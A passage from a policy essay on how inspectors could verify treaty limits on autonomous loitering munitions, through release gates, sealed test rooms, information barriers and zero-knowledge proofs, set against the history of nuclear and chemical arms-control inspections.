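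However, the gate depends on a position reading and a radio message, and jamming affects both. The radio is the easier problem because the gate checks the code in the approval message, regardless of which radio carried it or how often the army changes the frequency. The army can therefore leave the radio unfrozen and keep only the check and its key under seal.

The position reading is harder because, when jamming blocks satellite navigation, some drones find their way by comparing camera pictures with a map, often with a neural network. If the gate relied on that network, R1 would depend on software that the army needs to update. The gate can instead fall back on a cruder limit that uses only its clock. A munition that never exceeds 150 kilometres an hour over the ground can't be more than 25 kilometres from its launch point after ten minutes. In many cases, that limit would keep the munition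 out of the next country, but it wouldn't confine it to a rectangle of ten kilometres by six.

No design helps much with R3. If a gate holds fire when a classifier detects a person, that classifier has to be frozen too. The person classifier might stay useful longer than a launcher classifier, because people change shape less than vehicles with improvised armour do, but the army could still want a new version to handle smoke or unfamiliar clothing.

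### The fleet nobody declared

Seals, hashes and samples apply only to munitions the host has shown to the inspectors. A host could keep 20,000 munitions with sealed gates in declared depots and another 5,000 without gates in a warehouse the inspectors don't know about. The inspectors could open all 20,000 and find nothing wrong. No architecture helps with this, because the host can use a different architecture in the hidden munitions.

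*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how early inspections to check that states without nuclear weapons were not building them concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Every weapons programme involved either came to light or ended before it produced a weapon, but Iraq came close. Governments then strengthened the inspections and made it much easier to investigate suspicious sites. Baker knows of no major failure in the strongest version of the system, which also relies on tips from intelligence agencies.

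The INF negotiators also had to worry about hidden missiles. Around the time the treaty was signed, the press reported that American intelligence had lost track of 36 SS-20s from two bases. The treaty required the Soviet Union to open the roofs of SS-25 garages on short notice, up to six times a year, so that satellites could see inside. The inspectors at Votkinsk watched for new missiles leaving the factory.

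Loitering munitions are much harder to watch in these ways. Many would fit in a garage, and Ukraine alone has hundreds of drone manufacturers, far too many to station inspectors at every factory. Unique identifiers, one of the nuclear methods Baker lists, might work better. If every lawful munition had to carry a registered tag, a single untagged one would be a violation, and nobody would have to work out what its software did. The wreckage that Kallenborn wants investigators to collect would then be more useful, because a dud without a tag or a gate would be evidence of a hidden fleet. But investigators would find the dud only after the attacks had begun, and a state would probably save its hidden fleet for a war it expected to win quickly.

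## Would states let inspectors see enough?

Inspectors can't seal a gate, hash a file or test a network unless the host lets them near a weapon that it may soon need. The evidence that convinces them may also help an enemy. If inspectors found that the munition over the valley fails to detect launchers under white netting, and told their own government, an opponent could use white netting to hide its launchers. Türkiye has already put on record its view that the expert group's report doesn't require states to share source code or training data.

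Nuclear inspectors have faced this conflict for decades. The IAEA, the international agency that inspects nuclear material, described it when the United States and Russia were preparing to submit plutonium from weapons for inspection. The agency had to be able to draw "credible and independent conclusions", while each state had to ensure that the agency learned nothing about how to design or make a warhead.

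### Covering what is secret

The simplest compromise is to let inspectors in but hide what is sensitive. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* calls this managed access. When one member state accuses another and demands an inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, put shrouds over equipment, log off its computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. It may also have the inspectors pick only a set number of buildings to enter. In return, it must allow as much access as it can. If it holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way, for example by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

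No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so the evidence comes from rehearsals. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, records the lessons of British trials at government sites. One lesson was that hosts can allow some form of access to any building, however sensitive. Another was that when hosts were too helpful, inspectors suspected they were being led.

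Shrouds work for chemical weapons because inspectors can often look for the banned substance without seeing the host's other secrets. They work less well for software. If the host shrouds the computer in an end-to-end munition, it hides what the inspectors came to examine. If the munition has a release gate, the host could cover the camera, radio and main circuit board and leave only the gate in view. But a shroud might then hide a second wire to the detonator, so the inspectors would also need to see the detonator and count the wires that reach it.

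The convention's timetable would also be too slow. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country and may take another 108 hours to let them into the site. In those 120 hours, 100 technicians working around the clock could replace 6,000 sealed gate boards, compared with about 400 under the INF Treaty's nine-hour limit.

### A machine that shows only pass or fail

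Covers don't help when inspectors need to measure the secret itself. The exact composition of a warhead's plutonium is classified, and an ordinary detector would show it to anyone who could see the screen. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. Their solution was an *information barrier*, which encloses the detector and its computer and outputs only a yes or a no.

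*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a machine that checks whether a closed container holds plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and whether the mass is above an agreed threshold. Shielded cabinets stop radio signals from getting in or out. The software is stored in memory that nobody can rewrite, and the secret readings are stored in memory that goes blank without power. If anyone breaks into the system during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power.

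The host and the inspector both have to trust this machine. The host fears that it will store or transmit the readings, and the inspector fears that it will show "yes" whatever is in the container. Each may distrust a machine supplied by the other, since the inspector could hide a transmitter in it and the host could hide a switch that forces a "yes". The inspector can't take the machine home afterwards and dismantle it, because the host can't be sure that no secret readings remain inside.

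The machine has two modes. In open mode, inspectors measure unclassified plutonium and see all the raw data, so they can check that the machine's answers are right. In secure mode, they see only a yes or no. The circuits that control the mode have no data connection to the circuits that measure, so the measuring equipment has no signal for telling the modes apart, which is the kind of signal Volkswagen's engine software used to cheat on emissions tests.

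American laboratories built two prototypes, in 1999 and 2000. Both had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when no diagnostic information was available, and engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested a separate display that would show error codes only to the host. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a report on a seminar in Vienna, lists authenticating the instruments to everyone's satisfaction as an unresolved problem. The American and Russian governments declared the initiative a success in 2002 and ended it. They never negotiated the agreements under which the machine would have been used.

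Britain and Norway later built a smaller, battery-powered version from commercial parts and tried it on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) explains that they wrote the device's software twice to see whether one program would be easier to authenticate. One was in a high-level language and the other in assembly code, which is close to the processor's own instructions. Although the software was far simpler than a weapon's, they called the result a research tool and expected difficulties in using it operationally.

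Norway and the United Kingdom also rehearsed a visit to a nuclear weapons site in December 2010, with Norwegians as the inspectors. The British hosts withheld the building plans and wouldn't discuss how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors therefore couldn't judge whether their seals would work or whether the host could fool the radiation detector, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy. The two countries concluded that improvised visits are unlikely to be worth much, because a cautious host will restrict them heavily. A treaty on munitions should therefore name the chip, the connector and the test procedure before anyone reaches the depot.

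Good relations would not be enough either. Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust in the other side's intentions from confidence in one's own ability to detect cheating, and argue that inspections must produce confidence even where there is little trust. That is difficult even for close allies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes a joint exercise by the United States and Britain in which participants' confidence was easily disrupted.

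### One computer in a sealed room

The software counterpart of an information barrier is a computer with no outside connection, in a room that both sides guard. The host brings its network and the inspectors bring 30,000 labelled pictures. A program that both sides have read runs the pictures through the network, counts the people the network misses, and prints "pass" if the miss rate is below the treaty's limit. Both sides then destroy the computer's memory together. The inspectors would still have to compare hashes to confirm that the network in the room is the one in the munitions.

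Inspectors can make their own test samples for AI, an advantage they lacked with plutonium. They can train a network to overlook people, run it on the computer before the host's network arrives, and see whether the program prints "fail". Nuclear inspectors had to use unclassified plutonium that might not resemble the plutonium in a warhead.

The output has to be very short. A single pass or fail reveals one bit of information, while a list of results for all 30,000 pictures would show inspectors which camouflage works. Even pass or fail could reveal too much if inspectors could choose the limit each time. They could ask whether the miss rate is below 50 per cent, then below 25 or 75, and so on, and know it to within 0.1 percentage points after ten questions. The treaty should therefore fix both the limit and the number of runs.

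Two long reports have assessed such methods, though both focus more on the development of large AI models than on weapons. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call computing facilities that every party trusts "a tall order", and expect most of the methods they review to need years of research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also says that small trusted clusters still need to be built. It covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and several of its methods, such as power meters in data centres, would be of little use for inspecting 10,000 munitions in crates. The sealed room should be easier to set up for munitions, because a targeting network small enough to run on a munition would probably run on one desktop computer.

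Secure hardware might replace some of the guards. In *confidential computing*, a processor keeps its memory encrypted and runs only code that both sides have approved, which hides the host's weights from the inspectors and the inspectors' pictures from the host. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions soon but doubt that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. They have good reason, since researchers have extracted keys from Intel processors. The chip would be safer in the guarded room than in the host's own laboratory, where the host could try to open it unseen.

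Both reports consider interviews and protection for whistleblowers much closer to ready. A secret replacement of software across a fleet might involve 100 technicians. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Choosing loyal technicians for the job would make the odds much worse. Scher and Thiergart also point out that inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more physical access. Armies would much prefer that inspectors use more technology and get less physical access.

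### Proving an answer without showing the network

A *zero-knowledge proof* could make the room unnecessary. The host publishes a commitment to its network, such as a hash, and later proves that the same network produced a particular output from a particular input. The inspector can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Many recent systems rely on a procedure called sumcheck, which lets an inspector check an enormous sum without adding it up. This suits neural networks because most of their work consists of adding up products. Suppose the host has four secret numbers, 2, 5, 1 and 4, and claims that they add up to 12. It first finds a formula that produces them when a and b are each 0 or 1:

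f(a, b) = 2 − a + 3b

1. The host adds f(a, 0) and f(a, 1) and sends the result, s(a) = 7 − 2a. The inspector checks that s(0) + s(1) = 7 + 5 = 12.
2. The inspector picks a random value for a, say 10, and calculates s(10) = −13.
3. The host sends f(10, b) = 3b − 8. The inspector checks that its values at b = 0 and b = 1, which are −8 and −5, add up to −13.
4. The inspector picks a random b, say 7, which gives 13. The host uses its commitment to prove that f(10, 7) really is 13.

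If the host claimed a total of 13, it would have to send a different straight line in step 1. Two different lines meet at one point at most, so a randomly chosen value of *a* would almost certainly expose the lie in a later step. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. The lines reveal something about the secret numbers, so zero-knowledge versions use random masks to hide the lines.

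The drawback is that proofs are slow to produce. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) still rated the method as needing research before anyone could use it with the largest models. Two systems that appeared in November have changed the situation considerably. The table shows how long several systems take, using tokens (words or parts of words) as the unit for language models. The figure for the *ZKTorch* (2025) compiler comes from *DiFR* (2025), those for zkPyTorch from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), and those for Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026).

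| System | Model | Time to produce a proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch | Language model, 7 billion parameters | 2,646 seconds per token | Yes |
| zkPyTorch | Language model, 8 billion parameters | 150 seconds per token | Yes |
| zkPyTorch | Image classifier VGG-16 | 2.2 seconds per image | Yes |
| Sable | Language model, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
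| FlashProve | Language model, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token passage, in batches of 24 | Yes |

Sable's proof covers every token in a reply, whereas FlashProve by default checks only the one token that follows a passage. Both need far more computing than an ordinary run of the model. Sable needs 41 to 50 times as much, according to Solberg, and FlashProve needs 70 to 95 times as much, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. *zkComposer* (2026) measured an earlier system that took 147.7 seconds to prove a response the model had produced in 0.095 seconds, or about 1,560 times as long.

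The image classifier is the best guide to how long proofs would take for a munition. At 2.2 seconds each, proofs for 30,000 test pictures would take about 18 hours. A munition that dives for 21 seconds and takes 30 pictures a second produces 630 pictures, and proofs for those would take 23 minutes. The host could produce the proofs in a laboratory after the attack, using the recorded pictures, so the munition wouldn't have to carry the extra computer.

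Hiding the weights isn't enough if inspectors still see every answer, because they would again learn which camouflage works. The proof should reveal only the total, such as "at most 600 people missed in 30,000 pictures". In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe a similar proof for language models, which shows that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chose. The system, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), took 15.7 seconds for its smallest model and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many. Its proof covers only some of the model's operations. In early work on direct verification, the thesis *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* certifies the robustness of small networks without revealing their parameters.

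Some of the fast methods would be dangerous for a host because they reveal model weights. Solberg warns that Sable would reveal a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, and 30,000 test pictures would exceed that if each needed its own proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a run of a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds, but each proof reveals some of the weights to the checker.

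A zero-knowledge proof doesn't show that the committed network was the one in the munition, or that the input came from a real camera. It also applies to an exact integer version of the network, which can behave differently from the usual version. Sable's integer version of the 32-billion-parameter model picked the same next token as the usual version only 86.3 per cent of the time. If a host ran the proof on the integer version but flew the usual one, the proof would not cover the network in the munition. A treaty would therefore have to require the munition to run the integer version.

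Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs mainly as a way for customers to check which model answered them, and adds that they could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. A supplier would instead need to check how an army uses its model. While the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can read the requests, refuse some of them and cut off the service. Once the army has the weights on a classified network or inside a munition, the supplier can no longer see the requests. A proof that the model wrote a list of targets would help little, because it wouldn't show whether anyone reviewed the list before the attack.

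### What each design gives away

| Design | What inspectors need to examine | What an enemy could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | All the weights | What the munition recognises, how to fool it and how to copy it |
| Neurosymbolic | Rules and thresholds, plus the perception network for R3 | When the munition attacks and when it holds back |
| Rule-constrained | The gate, its trusted inputs and the line to the detonator | Mostly limits that the treaty already makes public |

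An enemy who has the network's weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel in the picture would affect the score, and find out which changes to a launcher's paint would lower the score the most. They could also put the network in their own munitions.

Inspecting a gate reveals much less, because code that compares a clock with a deadline is no military secret. The approval key has to stay hidden, but inspectors can check the code without it. A gate that uses a classifier to hold fire when it detects a person is more sensitive. If the enemy had the classifier's weights, it could design a pattern that the classifier mistakes for a person and paint it on every launcher. Dummies might fool the classifier even without the weights, but having the weights would let the enemy test its patterns in advance.

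Explicit targeting rules are the easiest for inspectors to read, which also makes states reluctant to show them. Rules of engagement are usually classified because an enemy who knows them can exploit them. For example, an enemy who knows that a munition never attacks within 300 metres of a hospital can park its launchers 250 metres from one. The enemy could learn this from written rules in a minute, but would need many experiments to work it out from an end-to-end network. An army might therefore be more willing to hand over the network than the rules, even though inspectors couldn't understand it.

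### An open engine and secret orders

Armies can avoid much of this by separating the program that applies the rules from the data for each mission. The proof of the release gate already works this way. It holds for every possible rectangle, so inspectors don't need to know which one the commander will choose.

After an attack, investigators want to know whether the crater lies inside the rectangle, which may still be secret. The host could seal the rectangle at launch with

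h = H(x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂, r)

where H is the hash function, the first four numbers are the positions of the sides and r is a long random number. If the crater is at (x, y), the host then proves in zero knowledge that the sealed values satisfy x₁ ≤ x ≤ x₂ and y₁ ≤ y ≤ y₂. Compared with a proof about a neural network, these four comparisons are very little work.

The random number r is needed because a hash hides only data that nobody can guess. Suppose the rectangle lies in a region of 100 by 100 kilometres and its sides follow a one-kilometre grid. There are 5,050 ways to choose two of the 101 grid lines in each direction, which makes 5,050², or about 25.5 million, possible rectangles. Without r, an inspector could hash them all on a laptop and see which one matched.

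Targeting rules can be divided in a similar way. Arkin's governor already kept prohibitions from the laws of war apart from the commander's rules of engagement. Suppose the munition attacks only if an open set of rules and a secret set both permit it:

attack → open ∧ secret

Whatever the secret rules contain, they can therefore stop an attack but can't authorise one that the open rules forbid. For example, the open rules might require a "launcher" score of at least 0.9, while a secret rule raises the minimum to 0.95. Inspectors don't need to read the secret rules, but they do need to confirm that those rules can only add restrictions, because the guarantee fails if the secret file can also grant exceptions.

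Some properties still depend on the secret part. For example, the munition's secret plans may determine whether it always abandons its target after a recall message. The two sides could run a model checker on those plans in the sealed room and let out only "pass" or "fail". The check would be quick for an agent as small as the one with 24 situations. If the plans failed, only the host should see the run that broke the property, because that run would reveal some of the rules.

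Inspectors who don't read the rules might miss a loophole such as the 29-minute delay at the hospital, because the sealed computer checks only the properties they thought to ask about.

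## Would armed forces build weapons that can be checked?

Inspectors can check a release gate without learning the owner's secrets, but only if the owner has built one. No treaty requires owners to build one, and armed forces are choosing the designs of their next weapons now. In June 2026 the US Air Force awarded production contracts for its first combat drones that fly alongside crewed fighters (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

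| System | Closest design | Separate release function? |
|---|---|---|
| US drones that fly beside fighters | Rule-constrained for flying; unknown for weapons | A human decides on release, but public sources don't tell what enforces this |
| X-62A test aircraft | Rule-constrained, with a learned pilot | No live weapons to release |
| Drones that home after losing their radio link | A trained tracker feeding ordinary steering code | Varies, and makers rarely describe it |
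| Language models in planning and targeting | None of the three, because the output is advice to staff | Yes, since the weapon is a separate machine, but the route from advice to firing order is mostly secret |

### Drones that fly beside fighters

The U.S. Air Force calls these drones Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Anduril makes the YFQ-44A and General Atomics the YFQ-42A. Both follow the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard that splits the software into two parts. According to the Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the manufacturer supplies the "flight autonomy", which does the basic flying, and a software company supplies the "mission autonomy", which handles tactics.

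The Air Force validated the open architecture standard in February 2026. It describes flight tests of the General Atomics drone with mission software from RTX Collins, and of Anduril's drone with software from Shield AI, in *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. Smith (2026) reports in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* that an Anduril drone later switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's own during a single flight.

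This closely resembles Mittelsteadt's division into zones, with a published interface separating a stable part from replaceable software. But the Air Force drew the boundary to keep the aircraft airworthy, whereas an arms inspector would want one between the mission software and the missile. The official overview, Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, mentions no weapon release function. Weapons have a separate standard, which Open Arsenal's *Weapon Open System Architecture (WOSA)* lists as not yet available.

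In July 2026, a YFQ-44A drone fired a missile at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert. The Air Force's announcement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, says that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". It also quotes a general praising the drone's ability to carry out the firing sequence autonomously within limits set by the pilot. These statements are compatible if a person gives the order to fire and software carries out the sequence.

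Neither statement covers whether anything, such as a separate circuit, would block the order if the mission software issued it itself. The answer could determine whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon under the expert group's capability test. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year* reports an earlier, narrower assurance that humans would keep the authority to release weapons through developmental testing, with no commitment about later use.

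### Learned pilots and homing drones

In DARPA tests in 2022 and 2023, programs trained by reinforcement learning flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, within fixed limits, at times in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. If the aircraft exceeded those limits, a monitor disconnected the program and returned control to the pilots on board, who could also switch the program off. DARPA reported that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, and that the pilots never had to switch the program off during a dogfight.

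The engineers could change the program so often because they didn't rely on it for safety, much as with a release gate. But the X-62A's limits protected the aircraft and its crew, so they don't show whether a similar arrangement would work for weapons.

No army is likely to give up autonomous navigation in its drones for a treaty. In Ukraine, both sides use small drones that home on a target after jamming has cut the radio link. The operator picks a vehicle on a screen, and an onboard computer tracks it and steers for the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about seven drones per hit without autonomous navigation and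 fewer than two with it.

R4, the rule on human approval, doesn't require the munition to stay linked to its operator until impact. The operator can approve the attack before the link fails, and a gate can store the approval. At 150 kilometres an hour, a munition covers the last two kilometres in 48 seconds, so an approval that expires after 60 seconds would last until impact. Without the link, however, the operator couldn't call off the attack if a bus stopped beside the launcher during those 48 seconds. The tracker might also lose the launcher behind a tree and lock onto the bus.

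Inspectors would want to know whether the same computer can also choose a target by itself. They couldn't tell from the hardware, and manufacturers have little reason to publish the answer.

### Software that advises people

*Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Pentagon's Project Maven used neural networks to recognise and classify targets in large amounts of battlefield data. Language models have since come into military use as well. In 2025, for example, the Pentagon hired the company Scale AI to build Thunderforge, which uses language models to help draft and test military plans.

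A mistake in one of these tools can lead to an attack even if the tool isn't connected to a detonator. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, cites a Military Times investigation of a Tomahawk strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. According to the investigation, Maven had probably processed old data that still classified the school as a military compound.

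If that account is right, a release gate on the missile wouldn't have helped, because the missile went where people had sent it. An explicit rule earlier in the process might have helped, such as one that kept the planning software from listing any building whose use nobody had confirmed in the past 30 days. Inspectors could read and test such a rule, although they couldn't tell whether the person who confirmed the building's use had looked carefully.

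CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This fits the expert group's description of an autonomous weapon system. The proposal would also let inspectors check planning software, which armies would probably resist more than letting them check a gate.

### Benefits an army gets anyway

Dividing up the software is useful to an air force even without inspections, because the air force can buy the aircraft from one company and the mission software from another, and replace either supplier later. Novelly reports that six other companies will compete to develop the drones' autonomy software. Britain has a similar open standard, which the UK government's *PYRAMID Exploiter's Pack* justifies on grounds of affordability and software reuse.

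Testing also gets cheaper. *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* explains that the Air Force can update mission software without affecting airworthiness. FLYING Magazine's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy* describes how developers plug in new software while the flight-certified parts stay largely unchanged.

Modular designs also help military lawyers, who have to review whether a new weapon can comply with the law of war. According to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026), these designs produce records from simulations and flights that help lawyers judge whether a weapon behaves predictably. It also warns that many companies keep their algorithms secret, which limits what even the government's own reviewers can examine. If a supplier withholds code from the state, the state can't show that code to inspectors.

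The army therefore pays for much of the redesign anyway, but it doesn't get a boundary at the trigger. Without one, modular software makes an inspector's job harder. Open Arsenal advertises that autonomy software can move between aircraft in hours, and that new behaviours can reach the whole fleet at once. Such an update would make any inspection of the old software out of date across the fleet on the same day.

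### What a gate would cost

Armies would resist some of the rules more than the gate that enforces them. Suppose jamming prevents approval in 40 out of 100 encounters. Under R4, the army would have to forgo those 40 attacks whatever design it used, because an end-to-end munition that obeyed the rule would also hold fire. The gate removes only the option of breaking the rule secretly. A government that values this option is unlikely to say so in negotiations and will probably cite delay instead.

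The gate's check takes a small fraction of a second. A human may need 20 seconds or more. That delay matters little when the target is a parked launcher, but it would be too slow for defending a ship against incoming missiles. A treaty could exempt such defences, but it would need a way to stop states from using the exempted software elsewhere.

The cost of a gate and its seal matters most for cheap weapons. If they added $50 to a $500 drone, the same budget would buy 9 per cent fewer drones. If they added $50 to a $50,000 munition, it would buy 0.1 per cent fewer munitions.

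Performance is a more serious worry for neurosymbolic designs, which split a task that one network could learn as a whole. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much performance a weapon loses this way. The nearest evidence comes from drone racing. In 2023 Yunlong Song and colleagues at the University of Zurich compared two controllers. One planned a path and then followed it, while the other was a single network trained directly to minimize its time. The network flew better, which the researchers attributed to the planned path restricting what the first controller could do.

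A different split reduced performance much less, if at all. In the same year, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues, also from Zurich, raced a drone that used its camera to estimate its position and passed the estimate to a separate network that flew the drone. It won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. They didn't race it against a version trained as a whole, so we don't know how much performance the split lost, but the loss was evidently small enough for the drone to beat human champions.

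A targeting system divides the work in roughly the second way, with one part recognising the vehicle and another deciding what to do. Racing is still a poor guide to recognising camouflaged launchers. A network trained as a whole might use faint clues that are lost when one part passes the other only a label such as "launcher, 0.91". A gate avoids this problem because it leaves the network intact.

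### What the United States asks of its own weapons

U.S. policy already requires some of what a gate would provide. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its attacks within the period and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. This requirement is close to R1. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and repeat the review if the algorithms, targets or missions change substantially. The directive doesn't prescribe a software architecture.

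Outsiders can't tell how well this works. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The deputy secretary can waive most of that review when there is an urgent military need. The Pentagon declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that there is no agreement on which weapons count as autonomous.

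The directive may also have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. One aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week later, worried that a rapid update could shorten testing and reduce human judgement over the use of force. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear from public sources whether the Pentagon met it.

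Pressure for speed isn't necessarily a reason to reject gates, because with them reviewers wouldn't have to re-examine the limits on place and time after every software change. The Air Force already accepts this reasoning for airworthiness. But a Pentagon that wanted fewer obstacles could also drop the repeat reviews without installing gates.

### When states have accepted inspectors

Even an army that built gates for its own reasons might not let foreign inspectors examine them. At an online event held by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026, researchers used the centre's database of arms control agreements to study when states have accepted oversight.

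Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the top level, an independent body has access and can confirm what states report. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, or about 50, fall into the lowest level, which has no oversight.

A heading in the article applies that figure to "all regulated weapons", but the researchers counted agreements, so a minor declaration counts as much as the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The count also starts in 1817, so it includes many decades before satellites or international inspectorates existed. The article doesn't give the coding rules, and its examples don't fit its definitions well. It lists SALT, INF and START among the treaties with independent verification, although in all three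 the two governments monitored each other, and SALT had no inspectors. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* lists the centre's study of verification since the 19th century as still forthcoming.

The trend over time is probably more informative. Tefera and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. They conclude that strong verification needs "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". Later in the article, they instead say that rivals accepted inspection when they could lose everything to undetected cheating and had no other way to detect it. This explanation fits the history better, since the Americans who shone flashlights into a missile canister at Votkinsk were there because the two sides had little trust in each other.

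In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues scored the strength of verification in 31 agreements from the same database on a scale of 0 to 100. The score combines six features, such as how deep inspectors' access goes and whether a state can refuse an inspection.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
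| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with large exceptions. Miars and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the politics of each negotiation. That is plausible, but they inferred the influence of politics from the differences that danger didn't explain, rather than measuring it. A flawed score would also leave unexplained differences. The Antarctic Treaty scores below the Biological Weapons Convention, even though the treaty lets its members' observers inspect any station at any time and the convention has no inspectors.

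The finding that two rivals tend to accept stronger verification than a large group does is more convincing, because the three highest scores all belong to treaties between Washington and Moscow. It suggests that the expert group in Geneva, which works by consensus among many states, is less likely to agree to strong verification. Inspections of sealed gates might be more likely in a deal between two neighbours who both fear a surprise drone attack.

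Tefera and colleagues recommend another way to avoid the need for consensus. In 2007 a group of states left the CCW's deadlocked talks and negotiated a ban on cluster munitions, with a two-year deadline and no vetoes. Tefera and colleagues count 111 states that signed it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The ban also relies mainly on self-reporting by states, which is the second of the four levels Tefera and colleagues describe. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could strengthen the norm without giving inspectors access to any munitions.

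### Politics or methods?

One reading of this history is that inspection technology hardly matters. The governments never used the plutonium-checking machine that the Trilateral Initiative built. The two leaders had already signed the INF Treaty more than a year before inspectors took their benchmark neutron measurements.

The nuclear test ban of 1963 supports the opposite view, because it covered only tests that states could already detect from outside each other's territory. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Better seismographs might not have settled this dispute, since the Soviets also feared spying.

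Methods therefore seem to matter most once governments want an agreement. They can't make governments want one, but they affect what it can include and how long it takes to implement. For loitering munitions, the delay could be long. If governments agreed on inspections in 2030 and their depots were full of munitions without gates, inspectors would have to wait for the owners to rebuild or replace them. An army might use up its stock within months during a war but could keep the same munitions for a decade or more in peacetime.

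Preparing for inspection is cheapest when an army orders a new weapon. According to a summary by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, of work by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, procurement is the stage at which states carry out legal reviews and specify how humans and machines will interact. A contract could require a single line to the detonator, with a socket on it where a gate would fit. This would cost little, reveal nothing, and be useful for the army's own safety tests. The government could decide later whether to let anyone inspect the weapon.
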